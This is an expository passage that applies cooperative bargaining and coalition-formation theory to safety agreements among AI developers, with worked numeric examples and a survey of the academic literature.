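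A modeller can include some of these difficulties by subtracting a fixed amount from what each member of a departing coalition gets, as in a version of the core described by Martínez Mori and Toriello. In the three-developer example, subtracting 1 from each member is enough to make the accord stable, since C gains exactly 1 by leaving with B. But the same deduction also makes all three pacts stable, so whichever agreement the developers reached first could last, even if it left one of them out.

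Players who anticipate each other's responses can sometimes sustain cooperation without a contract. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) applies the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set to players who choose between cooperating and defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable if the players can only move independently, but only mutual cooperation is stable if they can also move together. A developer that expects its rival to respond has less reason to speed up, because it will not keep the payoff of 8 for long. But the rival can respond only to what it sees, and Chwe's theory assumes that every move is public. A developer that can secretly train a more capable model has much less reason to fear its rival's reaction.

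## Choosing one agreement among several

When several agreements would each leave every developer better off than no agreement, the developers must still choose one, and they will rank the options differently. Bargaining theory offers several rules for choosing. The main rules usually lead to the same result when there are two developers and they can pay each other, but without payments the results differ, sometimes by a lot.

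Suppose the cautious developer A and the commercial developer C are negotiating an agreement to share safety tests and limit their speed. Payoffs are gains over having no agreement, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). With no speed limit, the shared tests are worth 6 to C and nothing to A. A stricter limit raises A's gain *x*, up to a maximum of 4, and lowers C's gain *y* at an increasing rate:

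*y* = 6 − 3*x*²/8.

Every limit in this range is efficient, because any change that helps one developer hurts the other.

### Four rules and four answers

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. Here the product is 6*x* − 3*x*³/8, which is highest when *x* is about 2.31 and *y* is 4. Very lopsided agreements score badly under this rule because a product is small if either factor is close to zero.

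Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement the other would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the maximums are 4 for A and 6 for C, and the fraction is about 62 percent.

The *egalitarian solution* gives both parties the same gain. A fourth, utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains, regardless of how they are divided.

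| Rule | A's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.31 | 4.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.47 | 3.71 |
| Egalitarian | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Largest sum | 1.33 | 5.33 |

A prefers the egalitarian rule and C prefers to maximise the sum. If they try to settle this by first agreeing on a rule, they will have the same dispute again, unless one rule is better justified than the others.

### The axioms behind the rules

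The usual justification is a list of *axioms*, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. Nash showed that only his solution satisfies the following four axioms. The outcome is efficient. Parties in identical positions get the same payoff. Changing the units of one party's utility does not change the agreement. Under the fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the choice stays the same if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not.

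Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution violates independence. Suppose a regulator rules out every agreement that would give A more than 2.5. The Nash solution still gives A 2.31, since that agreement is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on A's best possible gain, which falls from 4 to 2.5, so A's actual gain falls from 2.47 to 1.92, although nobody had proposed giving it more than 2.5.

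Whether this is a flaw depends on what the rule is for. In *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, Aumann (1983) finds the independence axiom unconvincing if the solution is an average of what might happen, because removing possible outcomes can change an average. He finds it much more convincing if the solution is a compromise that a group or an arbitrator chooses. Aumann recalls a committee of economic theorists that had chosen one of three candidates to invite as a speaker. When he remembered that one of the other two could not have come anyway and suggested reopening the discussion, the members thought he was joking, including one who had recently criticised the axiom in public.

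The Nash solution has its own weakness, which is that a developer can lose when the available agreements improve. Suppose two developers can choose among agreements worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or lotteries between them. The Nash solution is (75, 75). Now suppose a better way to verify compliance makes (100, 70) possible as well. For any payoff to the first developer, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the second developer loses 5 and would have a reason to obstruct the new method. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each developer's payoff rises from 75 to about 77.

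Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom that a party must not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the other party's best payoff stays the same. Under the egalitarian solution, no party loses when more agreements become possible, even if the other party's best payoff changes, but this solution does not satisfy the axiom about units.

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Largest sum |
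|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by one party's units | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unaffected by losing agreements nobody chose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No loss when the other party's best payoff is unchanged and options are added | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### When the units are arbitrary

As before, doubling all of C's payoffs changes only their units, not C's preferences. The table shows how the doubling affects the agreement, with C's gain converted back to the original units.

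| Rule | Original units (A, C) | After doubling C's payoffs (A, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.31, 4.00 | 2.31, 4.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.47, 3.71 | 2.47, 3.71 |
| Egalitarian | 2.88, 2.88 | 3.39, 1.69 |
| Largest sum | 1.33, 5.33 | 0.67, 5.83 |

If C's gains are measured in bigger numbers, C looks better off, so the egalitarian rule takes more from it to equalise the gains. The utilitarian rule shifts the agreement in C's favour, because C's gains then count for more in the sum.

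If both developers valued a dollar equally, money would give them a common unit. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would then all choose the limit with the highest total, 6.67, and split it equally, giving each developer 3.33. This would require C to pay A 2. Compared with the Nash solution without payments, A gains about 1 and C loses 0.67. C may therefore prefer that payments remain illegal, even though allowing them would raise the total.

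Without money, the parties cannot define equal gains until they agree on another common measure. They could compare months of delay, or changes in the probability of a catastrophe, but each would favour the measure that improved its own terms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that egalitarian solutions suit cases where the ratio between the parties' utility scales is given. An arbitrator with authority to set that ratio could use these solutions. Developers that can rely only on their own preferences must use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead.

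The agreement these two rules select doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, but it does depend on each party's attitude to risk. Suppose A becomes more risk-averse and evaluates each outcome by the square root of its old payoff. The Nash solution then gives A 1.79 in the old units instead of 2.31, because a more risk-averse party will concede more to avoid the chance of ending up with nothing. If this kind of caution is why a developer wants an agreement, it also leads to worse terms for that developer.

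### Shapley's method for larger groups

With three or more developers, a rule should also reflect what smaller groups can do, and none of the four rules above does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also waste possible gains. Suppose three developers can choose between agreements worth (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), or toss a coin to decide. Each could get at most 1, and the largest fraction of that maximum they can all get is one half. The rule would therefore give the third developer one half, even though it could get 1 without reducing what the others get.

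If payments are possible, the standard solution is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party gets the average amount it adds to the group's worth when the parties join one at a time in random order. In the earlier example with payments, each pair of developers can earn 5 and all three can earn 7.9. The first to join adds nothing, the second adds 5 and the third adds 2.9. Each developer is equally likely to be in any position, so each gets 2.63.

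In 1969 Shapley extended this to games without payments. The *Shapley NTU value* comes from the following procedure:

1. Choose a positive weight for each party and multiply its payoffs by that weight.
2. Pretend that the parties can transfer the weighted payoffs, so that each coalition is worth the highest weighted sum it can reach.
3. Calculate the Shapley value of this imaginary game and divide each party's share by its weight.
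4. Keep the result if the whole group can reach it without any transfers. Otherwise, try other weights.

Equal weights fail for A and C. The highest sum is 6.67, so each developer should get 3.33, but the speed limit that produces this sum gives A 1.33 and C 5.33. Only a payment could close the gap. If A's payoffs are weighted by 1.73 and C's by 1, the highest weighted sum is 8, so each developer should get 4 in weighted units. In unweighted units, that is 4/1.73, or 2.31, for A and 4 for C. The speed limit that maximises the weighted sum gives them exactly these payoffs without a payment. The result is the Nash solution, as it is in every two-party bargaining problem of this kind.

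According to Hart, a value for games without payments is usually expected, at minimum, to match the Shapley value when payments are possible, match the Nash solution when there are two parties, and not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. At least two other values meet this standard.

The *Harsanyi value*, which John Harsanyi developed in 1959 and 1963, also uses weights, but it requires every coalition, not just the whole group, to divide its payoffs in a way it can carry out. Each coalition gives all its members an equal weighted *dividend*, which may be negative. A party's payoff is the sum of its dividends from all the coalitions it belongs to.

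Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen's *consistent value* is easiest to understand through a bargaining procedure that Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) studied. A randomly chosen party makes a proposal, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If someone rejects it, there is a small risk that the proposer drops out and the others continue alone. The proposer therefore offers the others roughly what they expect from continuing. This procedure leads to the Shapley value when side payments are possible, to the Nash solution in pure bargaining, and to the consistent value in general. Any variation of it, within a certain class, that produces the Shapley value when payments are possible must produce the consistent value when they are not. In *An Axiomatization of the Consistent Non-Transferable Utility Value* (2005), Hart derived the same value from an axiom about the parties' marginal contributions.

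### A pact that two parties prefer to everything else

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that both Shapley's and Harsanyi's solutions can conflict with rational behaviour. The best-known example has three parties. Parties 1 and 2 can sign a pact that gives each of them ½. Either can instead sign with party 3 and get only *p*, which is less than ½, while party 3 gets 1 − *p*. Anyone left out of a pact gets 0, and all three together can only draw lots between the pacts.

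The pact between parties 1 and 2 gives both of them more than any other outcome, and they can sign it without party 3's permission, so it seems obvious that they will. But the Shapley NTU value gives each party ⅓, whatever *p* is, because with equal weights each pair is worth 1, as is the whole group, and the three parties look identical.

The other two values react to *p*. If *p* is 0.2, for instance, the results are as follows.

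| Prediction | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties 1 and 2 sign | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shapley NTU value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Harsanyi value | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Consistent value | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Under the Harsanyi value, parties 1 and 2 each get a dividend of 0.5 from their own pact. A pact between party 3 and either of them can give equal dividends of only 0.2 each, because party 3's partner gets no more than that. The dividends from the three pacts add up to 1.8, but the group has only 1 to distribute, so each party gives back 0.27.

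The consistent value is the average of three cases, one for each party. In each case, that party gives the others what they would get without it and keeps the rest, which here is nothing. Party 3 gets 0.8 in the cases for party 1 and party 2, so the consistent value gives the most to party 3, even though the others have least reason to want it.

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, defended Shapley's solution. The main argument for it is that a party that refuses an offer risks being left out. Suppose party 3 first offers *p* to party 1. If party 1 refuses, party 3 can make the same offer to party 2, and if party 2 accepts, party 1 gets nothing. Party 1 should therefore accept if it thinks the probability that party 2 would also refuse is below 2*p*. When *p* is 0.45, party 1 needs to be 90 percent sure that party 2 would refuse before it refuses itself. It is then quite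 plausible that each pact would sometimes form.

When *p* is 0.05, party 1 needs to be only 10 percent sure, and party 2 has just as little reason to accept the offer. The defence is no longer convincing, but the Shapley NTU value is still ⅓ each. The defence also assumes that parties 1 and 2 cannot talk to each other first. For a handful of AI developers whose executives know each other, Roth's prediction seems much better unless *p* is close to ½.

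### Counting payments that nobody can make

Wayne Shafer raised a related objection in *On the Existence and Interpretation of Value Allocations* (1980), using an example. In a simplified version, trader 1 owns a left glove, trader 2 owns a right glove, and both care only about matching pairs. Gloves are divisible. Trader 3 owns nothing, but values any single glove at ½. The Shapley NTU value gives traders 1 and 2 payoffs of 5/12 each and trader 3 a payoff of ⅙, even though trader 3 brings nothing to the market.

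Trader 3 gets a share because the procedure values its coalition with trader 1 at ½, the amount trader 3 would gain if trader 1 handed over its glove. But trader 1 would get nothing in return, so it would hand over the glove only if trader 3 could pay for it, which is impossible in this game. The final outcome must require no transfers, but under this procedure smaller coalitions can still derive bargaining power from transfers they cannot make.

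The Harsanyi value avoids this because each coalition's dividends must be feasible. Trader 1 can gain nothing from a coalition with trader 3, so the equal dividend is zero and trader 3 gets nothing. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated the Harsanyi solutions for Roth's and Shafer's examples and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". That is true of the glove market, but in Roth's game it depends on *p*. When *p* is 0.2, party 3 still gets 0.13 from a group that does not need it, and when *p* is 0.4, it gets 0.27.

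Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, argued more generally that similar difficulties often arise with cooperative solution concepts, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself as a sequence of moves. The outcome then depends on the procedure modelled. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure favours party 3 because it requires everyone still bargaining to agree, whereas one that let any two parties sign at once would favour parties 1 and 2. Using such a model therefore requires knowing how the negotiations will run.

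Roth (1986) continued the dispute with a reply, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann (1986) answered with a rejoinder under the same title. Two more economists, Scafuri and Yannelis, had joined the dispute by the time Aumann published *Value, Symmetry, and Equal Treatment* (1987). Hart's survey places the truth "somewhere in between".

### What Aumann's axioms imply

Axioms have not settled the matter because they are no more compelling than the examples. Aumann proved that the Shapley NTU value is the only solution that satisfies seven axioms, one of which is purely technical. Four of the others require that at least one solution exist, that it be efficient, that it not depend on anyone's units of utility, and that it satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. A fifth requires that if only one particular group can produce anything, and its members can divide the product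 freely, they share it equally.

The remaining axiom is *conditional additivity*. If the parties play two games at once, and the sum of a solution to one and a solution to the other is efficient in the combined game, then that sum is a solution to the combined game.

Conditional additivity is a stronger assumption than it looks, as Aumann's proof shows. One of the two games can be a trivial one in which the parties produce nothing and can only transfer payoff to each other. Adding it to a game without payments makes payments possible, so the axiom requires a solution of the original game to remain a solution once payments are allowed, provided it is still efficient.

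Roth's game shows why one might reject conditional additivity. The pact between parties 1 and 2 has a total of 1, as much as any outcome, so it stays efficient when payments become possible. But payments would change the negotiations, because party 3 could then offer party 1 more than ½ to switch sides, so there is no good reason for the outcome to stay the same. Conditional additivity treats developers that are legally barred from paying each other the same as developers that merely have no need to, even though their positions differ.

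The independence axiom matters less than people often assume. Aumann showed that without it, other solutions also satisfy the remaining axioms, but they all choose from among the Shapley NTU values.

The theorem also requires the whole group's feasible set to be smooth, with no corners. Aumann gives an example with a corner in which conditional additivity fails. Two parties can reach any payoffs that satisfy *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 6 and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 8, and the value is (4, 2). If they can also transfer payoff, the value becomes (3, 3), although (4, 2) is still efficient. Lotteries over a short list of agreements produce corners of this kind, so the axioms do not directly cover developers choosing among a few proposals. Roth's game has corners too, but rounding them off slightly would leave the value at ⅓ each.

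Axioms also do not settle the choice between Shapley's solution and Harsanyi's. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) derives the Harsanyi value from axioms that are formally identical to Aumann's but apply to a list of payoffs for each coalition rather than a single list for the whole group. The choice therefore depends largely on how much weight one gives the smaller coalitions, which are hard to ignore when there are only a few developers and any two could sign a pact.

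### How the disagreement point shifts the terms

Most of these solutions depend on what happens if negotiations fail. Suppose A decides that a race would be worse than it had thought, which lowers its disagreement payoff from 0 to −1. With everything else unchanged, the Nash solution now gives A 2 instead of 2.31 and raises C's gain from 4 to 4.5. A developer that fears a race more can therefore expect worse terms. If A instead raised its disagreement payoff to 1 by making a race less harmful to itself, for instance by building better defences against other companies' models, its gain would rise to 2.67.

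C can also lower A's disagreement payoff on purpose. Suppose C convinces A that, without an agreement, C will race with fewer safeguards than it otherwise would. This changes the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−2, −0.5), so C would also be worse off if they failed to agree.

| Rule | Without the threat (A, C) | With the threat (A, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.31, 4.00 | 1.83, 4.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.47, 3.71 | 2.25, 4.10 |
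| Egalitarian | 2.88, 2.88 | 2.38, 3.88 |
| Largest sum | 1.33, 5.33 | 1.33, 5.33 |

C gains under every rule except the utilitarian one, which ignores the disagreement point and already gives C the most. A ban on payments does not prevent this kind of extortion, because C's reward is a looser speed limit rather than money.

A threat can benefit C even if carrying it out would hurt C more than A. At the original Nash solution, a slightly stricter limit means C loses 1.73 units for each unit that A gains, so a small threat improves C's terms as long as the harm to C is less than 1.73 times the harm to A. As with a demand for payment, though, the threat works only if A believes it.

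In Harsanyi's approach, each party's share depends partly on what coalitions could achieve alone. Ray and Vohra (2024) characterise a solution that still maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement, but in which a coalition's threat only limits which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose a developer is due to get 5 out of 10 and another group offers it 3. Under this solution, the offer has no effect, because 5 is already better. If 3 counted as the developer's disagreement payoff, an equal split of the remaining 7 would raise its share to 6.5. Treating threats as limits therefore gives parties less reason to collect offers they would never accept.

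### Rules that give threats less weight

Researchers in AI alignment have looked for bargaining rules that reward threats less, partly because AI systems may one day negotiate with each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, starts from the *cooperative–competitive value*, or coco value, which the computer scientist Adam Kalai and the economist Ehud Kalai proposed for two parties that can pay each other. Each party starts with half of the highest total payoff they can reach together. If one party could secure a lead when each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, half of that lead is added to its share and subtracted from the other's.

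In the earlier deal in which A pays C to slow down, the highest total payoff is 13 and C leads by 8 in a race. C gets half of each, or 6.5 + 4 = 10.5. When C threatens to drop its safeguards, its lead grows to 9.5 and its payoff to 11.25. In general, a party that gains a costless way to do $1,000 of damage to its rival can demand $500 not to use it.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the coco value, which says that having more options never makes a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives that driver another option but a worse result. Similarly, a developer might make concessions to a rival that cannot avoid being dangerous, but refuse them to a rival that chooses to be dangerous.

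Diffractor proposes allowing only credible plans as the fallback. Each party's part must be its best response to the other's, so that it would still want to follow the plan if the talks failed. C's threat to drop its safeguards does not qualify, because C would get 9.5 by carrying it out, compared with 10 from an ordinary race. The fallback is then the ordinary race, and C's payoff returns to 10.5.

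There are often many such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them or to extend the idea to larger groups. One commenter objected that an agent able to commit itself in advance can make extreme threats credible. The commenter also thought the fallback should reflect what would actually happen if talks broke down, but nobody observes this when talks succeed.

A later candidate, the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), rewards threats less than the coco value does. In the simplest case, only C makes a decision and A can only pay. A then compensates C just enough to leave it as well off as under its favourite outcome, and keeps the rest. If C alone chooses the speed in the earlier deal, C gets 10 and A gets 3, with or without the threat. Subtler threats can still work, such as an action that hurts the rival only if it refuses to give in, but they gain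 less than under the coco value.

Under the ROSE approach to bargaining without payments, both parties fall short of their best outcomes by the same amount, measured at the local rate of exchange between their payoffs. In the speed-limit case, A gets 2.67, which is 1.33 below its maximum, and C gets 3.33, which is 2.67 below its maximum. These shortfalls count as equal because, at that point, each unit A gains reduces C's payoff by two. C's threat to race with fewer safeguards does not change this result, because it does not affect the best agreement either party could hope for. Some bargaining problems have several such agreements, so the parties still have to choose among them.

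*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies what happens if the parties never agree on a rule. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first side and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, they schedule no meeting and both sides get nothing. The paper lets the parties use programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their first demands clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the parties expect of each other, each does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each side a payoff of 1.

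The guarantee is weaker for A and C. Each is assured only of 0, because one efficient speed limit gives A nothing and another gives C nothing. That is no better than the original disagreement point, but better than the −2 and −0.5 they would get if C carried out its threat. Companies cannot read each other's plans as programs read code, but DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that conditional commitments, such as national climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones, could play a similar role.

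## Choosing partners when terms cannot be bought

Bargaining rules are useful when developers can adjust an agreement until everyone accepts it, but some agreements have fixed terms. If developers adopt a published testing standard as written, they cannot loosen it for one member or pay another to accept it, so each can only choose which group to join.

A *hedonic game* models this situation. Each player ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares about nothing else. The outcome is a *partition*, which places every player in exactly one coalition, possibly alone. Greenberg and Dreze (1980) introduced the idea in *Hedonic Coalitions*, where players cared about the goods they consumed as well as the group they were in. They found that an efficient outcome can require one coalition to transfer goods to another. Later models usually leave out the goods, so players have no means of payment.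 The result is an extreme NTU game in which each coalition offers its members just one list of payoffs, as Aziz and Savani explain in *Hedonic games* (2016).

Suppose A and B are careful developers and C and D are lax ones. Any two can sign a pact to test each other's unreleased models. Each partner gains 4 if both are careful, 3 if only one is, and 1 if neither is. A developer without a partner gets 0 but prefers that to a pact of three or four, because too many rivals would see its models.

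### Four kinds of stability

A partition can be stable in several senses, depending on who may move and whose permission they need:

- It is *core stable* if no coalition can block it.
- It is *Nash stable* if no single developer would rather be alone or in another existing coalition, whether or not that coalition wants it.
- It is *individually stable* if no developer can gain by moving alone without making a member of the coalition it joins worse off.
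- It is *contractually individually stable* if no developer can gain by moving alone without making someone worse off in either the coalition it joins or the one it leaves.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) gave the standard definitions of the last three in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*. Small examples are enough to show that all four differ.

| Partition | Core stable | Nash stable | Individually stable | Contractually individually stable |
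|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C and B with D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A with B, and C alone but eager to join | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B with C, and A alone, with cyclic preferences | No | No | No | Yes |

The first row uses the four developers' payoffs. No developer can gain by moving alone, because the only alternatives to a payoff of 3 are having no partner or joining a pact as its third member. But A and B can leave together and get 4 each.

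The second row has only three developers. A and B want to work with each other and nobody else, while C would rather join them than be alone. C's wish is enough to violate Nash stability, but it does not affect the other three kinds, because A and B would both be worse off if C joined.

The third row has the same cycle of preferences as the three developers' earlier pacts, in which A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Here all three would also rather be alone than in a three-way pact. If B and C form a pact, C would like to leave B for A, and A would welcome it. The pact holds only if B can veto C's departure.

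Which kind of stability matters depends on the agreement. Anyone can adopt a published standard, so Nash stability is the natural test for it. A pact that opens unreleased models to a partner requires an invitation, so individual stability is a better test. Contractual individual stability suits a long-term agreement that a member cannot leave without its partners' consent. Requiring consent can make almost any pact last, including one that two of the developers regret. The core is the right test if developers can negotiate a new pact without their current partners' knowledge, which a handful of companies surely can.

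Sometimes no partition passes both the core test and the Nash test. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) gives an example with five players who care only about the size of their group and prefer pairs to larger groups. Two members of any larger group would leave it to form a pair, so a core-stable partition can contain only pairs and single players. With five players, at least one is alone and would rather join any existing group, so the partition fails the Nash test.

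### When developers agree on who is careful

In 2001 the economists Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez found a simple condition, the *top-coalition property*, that guarantees a core-stable partition exists. The property holds if every non-empty set of players contains a *top coalition*, which is a coalition that each of its members likes at least as much as any other they could join within that set.

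The stable partition forms in steps. The top coalition of the whole group forms first, then the top coalition among the remaining players, and so on until nobody is left. The first coalition's members have no reason to leave, because they cannot do better in any other coalition. Members of the second could do better only with someone from the first, who will not join them. The same argument applies to every later coalition.

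Among the four developers, A and B form the top coalition because they get 4 each by partnering, the most either can get. C and D would each like a careful partner, but none is left, so they sign with each other and get 1 each.

The top-coalition property always holds for pacts of two if developers judge a partner only by how careful it is and agree on the ranking. In any set of developers, the two most careful are then each other's favourite partners. If one of them would rather have no partner, it is a top coalition by itself. Developers can disagree about their own places in the ranking, and each may think itself the most careful, as long as they all rank the others in the same order.

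For larger groups, if all members of each possible coalition rate it by the same number, such as an outside evaluator's estimate of its combined risk, then the coalition with the best rating is a top coalition. Agreeing on who is most careful does not guarantee a top coalition, because developers may still disagree about whether a third member is worth having.

A cycle can arise if developers mean different things by "careful". A may worry most about theft of its models and prefer B for its security. B may care most about tests for dangerous capabilities, which C does best, while C may prefer A for its internal oversight. Each developer's favourite partner then prefers someone else, so the three have no top coalition.

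Even this cycle is harmless if the developers do not mind a third member. Suppose each judges a group by the best partner in it, perhaps because it mainly wants access to that partner's safety research. All three can then sign together, and each gets its favourite partner. Aziz and Savani report that a core-stable partition always exists when players judge groups this way, rank the other players without ties, and prefer the smaller of two groups with the same best member. The cycle becomes a problem when extra members do harm, for instance by adding another place from which secrets can leak.

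*Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (Pycia, 2012) shows that if preferences can vary enough with circumstances, a core-stable partition exists in all circumstances if and only if preferences are always *pairwise aligned*. This means that whenever two players both belong to the same two coalitions, they prefer the same one. Preferences over the earlier three-developer accord were not aligned, because A preferred the accord to a pact with B, while B preferred the pact. A single such disagreement removes the guarantee of a stable partition, though one may still exist.

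Pycia also shows that preferences are suitably aligned if every coalition divides its output by Nash bargaining. Developers may therefore form stable groups when a fixed rule determines the terms within each group, even if nobody can attract a partner by offering a better share.

Another result guarantees a Nash-stable partition when each developer's payoff is the sum of what it gains or loses from each of its partners, and any two developers gain or lose the same amount from each other. When a developer gains by moving, half the sum of all payoffs rises by the same amount, because its old and new partners together also gain that amount. There are only finitely many partitions, so a series of such moves must end, and it ends at a Nash-stable partition.

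That argument fails when a lax developer, C, gains from working with a careful developer, A, but A would be better off alone. C joins A whenever they are apart, and A leaves whenever they are together, so no partition is Nash stable. The core does not have this problem, because C cannot form a pact without A's consent.

Without any such condition, deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete, a result Aziz and Savani credit to Coralio Ballester. This again matters little for five developers, who can form only 52 partitions.

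### How payments change the pairs

Now suppose the four developers' payoffs are in money and the developers can pay each other. C can offer A 1.5 to sign with C instead of B, and D can make the same offer to B.

| | Like with like | Mixed pairs, no payment | Mixed pairs, lax partner pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful developer | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Each lax developer | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total for all four | 10 | 12 | 12 |

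With the payment, a careful developer gets 4.5 instead of 4 and a lax one gets 1.5 instead of 1, so the mixed pairs form. These pairs are also stable, because A and B would need more than 9 between them to leave but can earn only 8 together, and C and D would need more than 3 but can earn only 2. Any payment between 1 and 2 would work, as long as both lax developers pay the same. If C paid less than D, A would offer to replace B as D's partner.

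*Beauty Is a Beast, Frog Is a Prince* (Legros and Newman, 2007) studies in general who pairs with whom when partners cannot freely transfer payoff. It adapts an example from the economist Gary Becker's work on marriage. Two "high" types produce 9 together, a high and a low type produce 7, and two low types produce 4. If couples must share equally, high types marry each other, because half of 9 is more than half of 7. This leaves the low types to marry each other, and the two couples produce 13 in total. If partners can divide the output as they like, two mixed couples form and produce 14 in total.

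Payments change which pairs form only if each member of a mixed pair gains between 2.5 and 4. Without payments, the careful developers pair with each other if that gain is below 4. With payments, mixed pairs form if it is above 2.5, the average of 4 and 1.

Whether real safety pacts fall in that range is uncertain. A careful developer may find flaws in a lax partner's models that the partner would have missed, while two careful developers may mostly find the same flaws, so mixed pairs would have a high value. But if a thief who breaks into one partner can steal both partners' secrets, a pact is about as safe as its weaker member and *m* is close to 1. Careful developers will then pair with each other whether or not payments are possible.

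The direction of payment matters too. Legros and Newman show that mixed couples form in their example if only low types can pay high types, but not if only high types can pay low types. When a mixed couple shares equally, only the high type has a better alternative, so the payment has to go to them. Likewise, C has to pay A. If some of the payment is lost, more than half must still arrive, since C will give up at most 2 and A needs more than 1.

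Suppose the law allowed such payments, but A gets less from a pact with C because that pact exposes it to more danger. If no sum makes up for the danger, A will refuse C's offer of 1.5 and sign with B. A might still be willing to pay C to become more careful, but in this example that payment would not change who pairs with whom, since C already wants to sign with A.

### A club of the careful

When developers cannot compensate each other for risk, they are likely to team up with others who are about as careful as they are. The careful ones form a club with strict common safeguards, and the rest sign a weaker agreement or none. This club can be stable but do little for safety, because it leaves out the developers whose behaviour most needs to change. Of the four developers, the two lax ones lose the partners who could have found the flaws in their models.

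However, attitudes to risk alone do not always predict who works with whom. In another of Legros and Newman's models, employers whose projects differ in riskiness hire workers who differ in wealth. Wealthier workers mind risk less, but they do not necessarily end up with the riskier projects, because wealth also affects how much it costs to motivate a worker. Similarly, a careful developer might choose a lax partner for a reason unrelated to danger, such as access to its computing power.

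A more direct reply to the prediction of a careful club is that A may want the riskiest developer inside the agreement because it is risky. If C causes a catastrophe, A suffers whether or not the two have a pact. A hedonic game cannot represent this motive because hedonic preferences "completely ignore inter-coalitional dependencies" (Aziz and Savani), so A's payoff in a pact with B is 4 regardless of what C and D do. Legros and Newman's model also assumes that a pair's payoffs do not depend on what others do.

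Suppose instead that each lax developer without a careful partner lowers each careful developer's payoff by 1. If A and B sign with each other, they get 4 − 2 = 2 each. If they take one lax partner each, they get 3 each. All four developers then do best in mixed pairs, and no payment is necessary. A and B prefer lax partners to each other whenever the harm from each lax developer without a careful partner exceeds 0.5.

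A accepts a less attractive partner because doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe. Even a developer that refuses to take money in exchange for risk can accept this trade, since it gives up some safety to gain safety elsewhere. Whether the prediction of a careful club holds therefore depends less on whether developers can pay each other than on how much harm outsiders can do and how much membership would reduce that harm.

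But the reply deals only with A's willingness to let C in, and C must also want to join. In this example C does, because a careful partner raises its payoff from 1 to 3. If strict safeguards cut C's sales so much that it got only 0.5 from a mixed pair, C would prefer to sign with D. A would then have to pay C more than 0.5 to join, and antitrust law would probably forbid that payment.

A modeller who wants to include harm from outsiders has to let each developer rank whole partitions, not just the coalitions it could belong to. With four developers, each would rank 15 partitions instead of eight coalitions. The guarantees for hedonic games do not automatically apply to these rankings. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives a three-player example with no stable partition.

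The same paper gives a strict sufficient condition for a *stable set* of partitions. For some number *k*, all players must have the same *k* partitions at the top of their rankings, though not necessarily in the same order. If *k* is more than 1, then for any two of these partitions, some coalition in the first must consist entirely of players who prefer the first to the second. Careful and lax developers would meet the first requirement if they all thought mixed pairs best, as in the example with harm from outsiders, but not if the lax ones preferred to be left alone.

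## Agreements that leave some developers outside

The feasible set *V*(*S*) can describe a coalition only if its members' payoffs do not depend on what outsiders do. This condition fails for AI developers, because a catastrophe at one company harms the others, and a company that slows down loses customers to competitors that don't.

Suppose six identical developers each choose whether to restrain their work or race. A developer that restrains its work lowers its own payoff by 1, but the lower risk gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. Each developer gets 0 if all six race and 6 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.4 if all six restrain their work. A developer that races alone gets 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, because it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining its own work. A developer that races outside an agreement can therefore get anything from 0 to 2.0, depending on how many of the other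 five restrain theirs.

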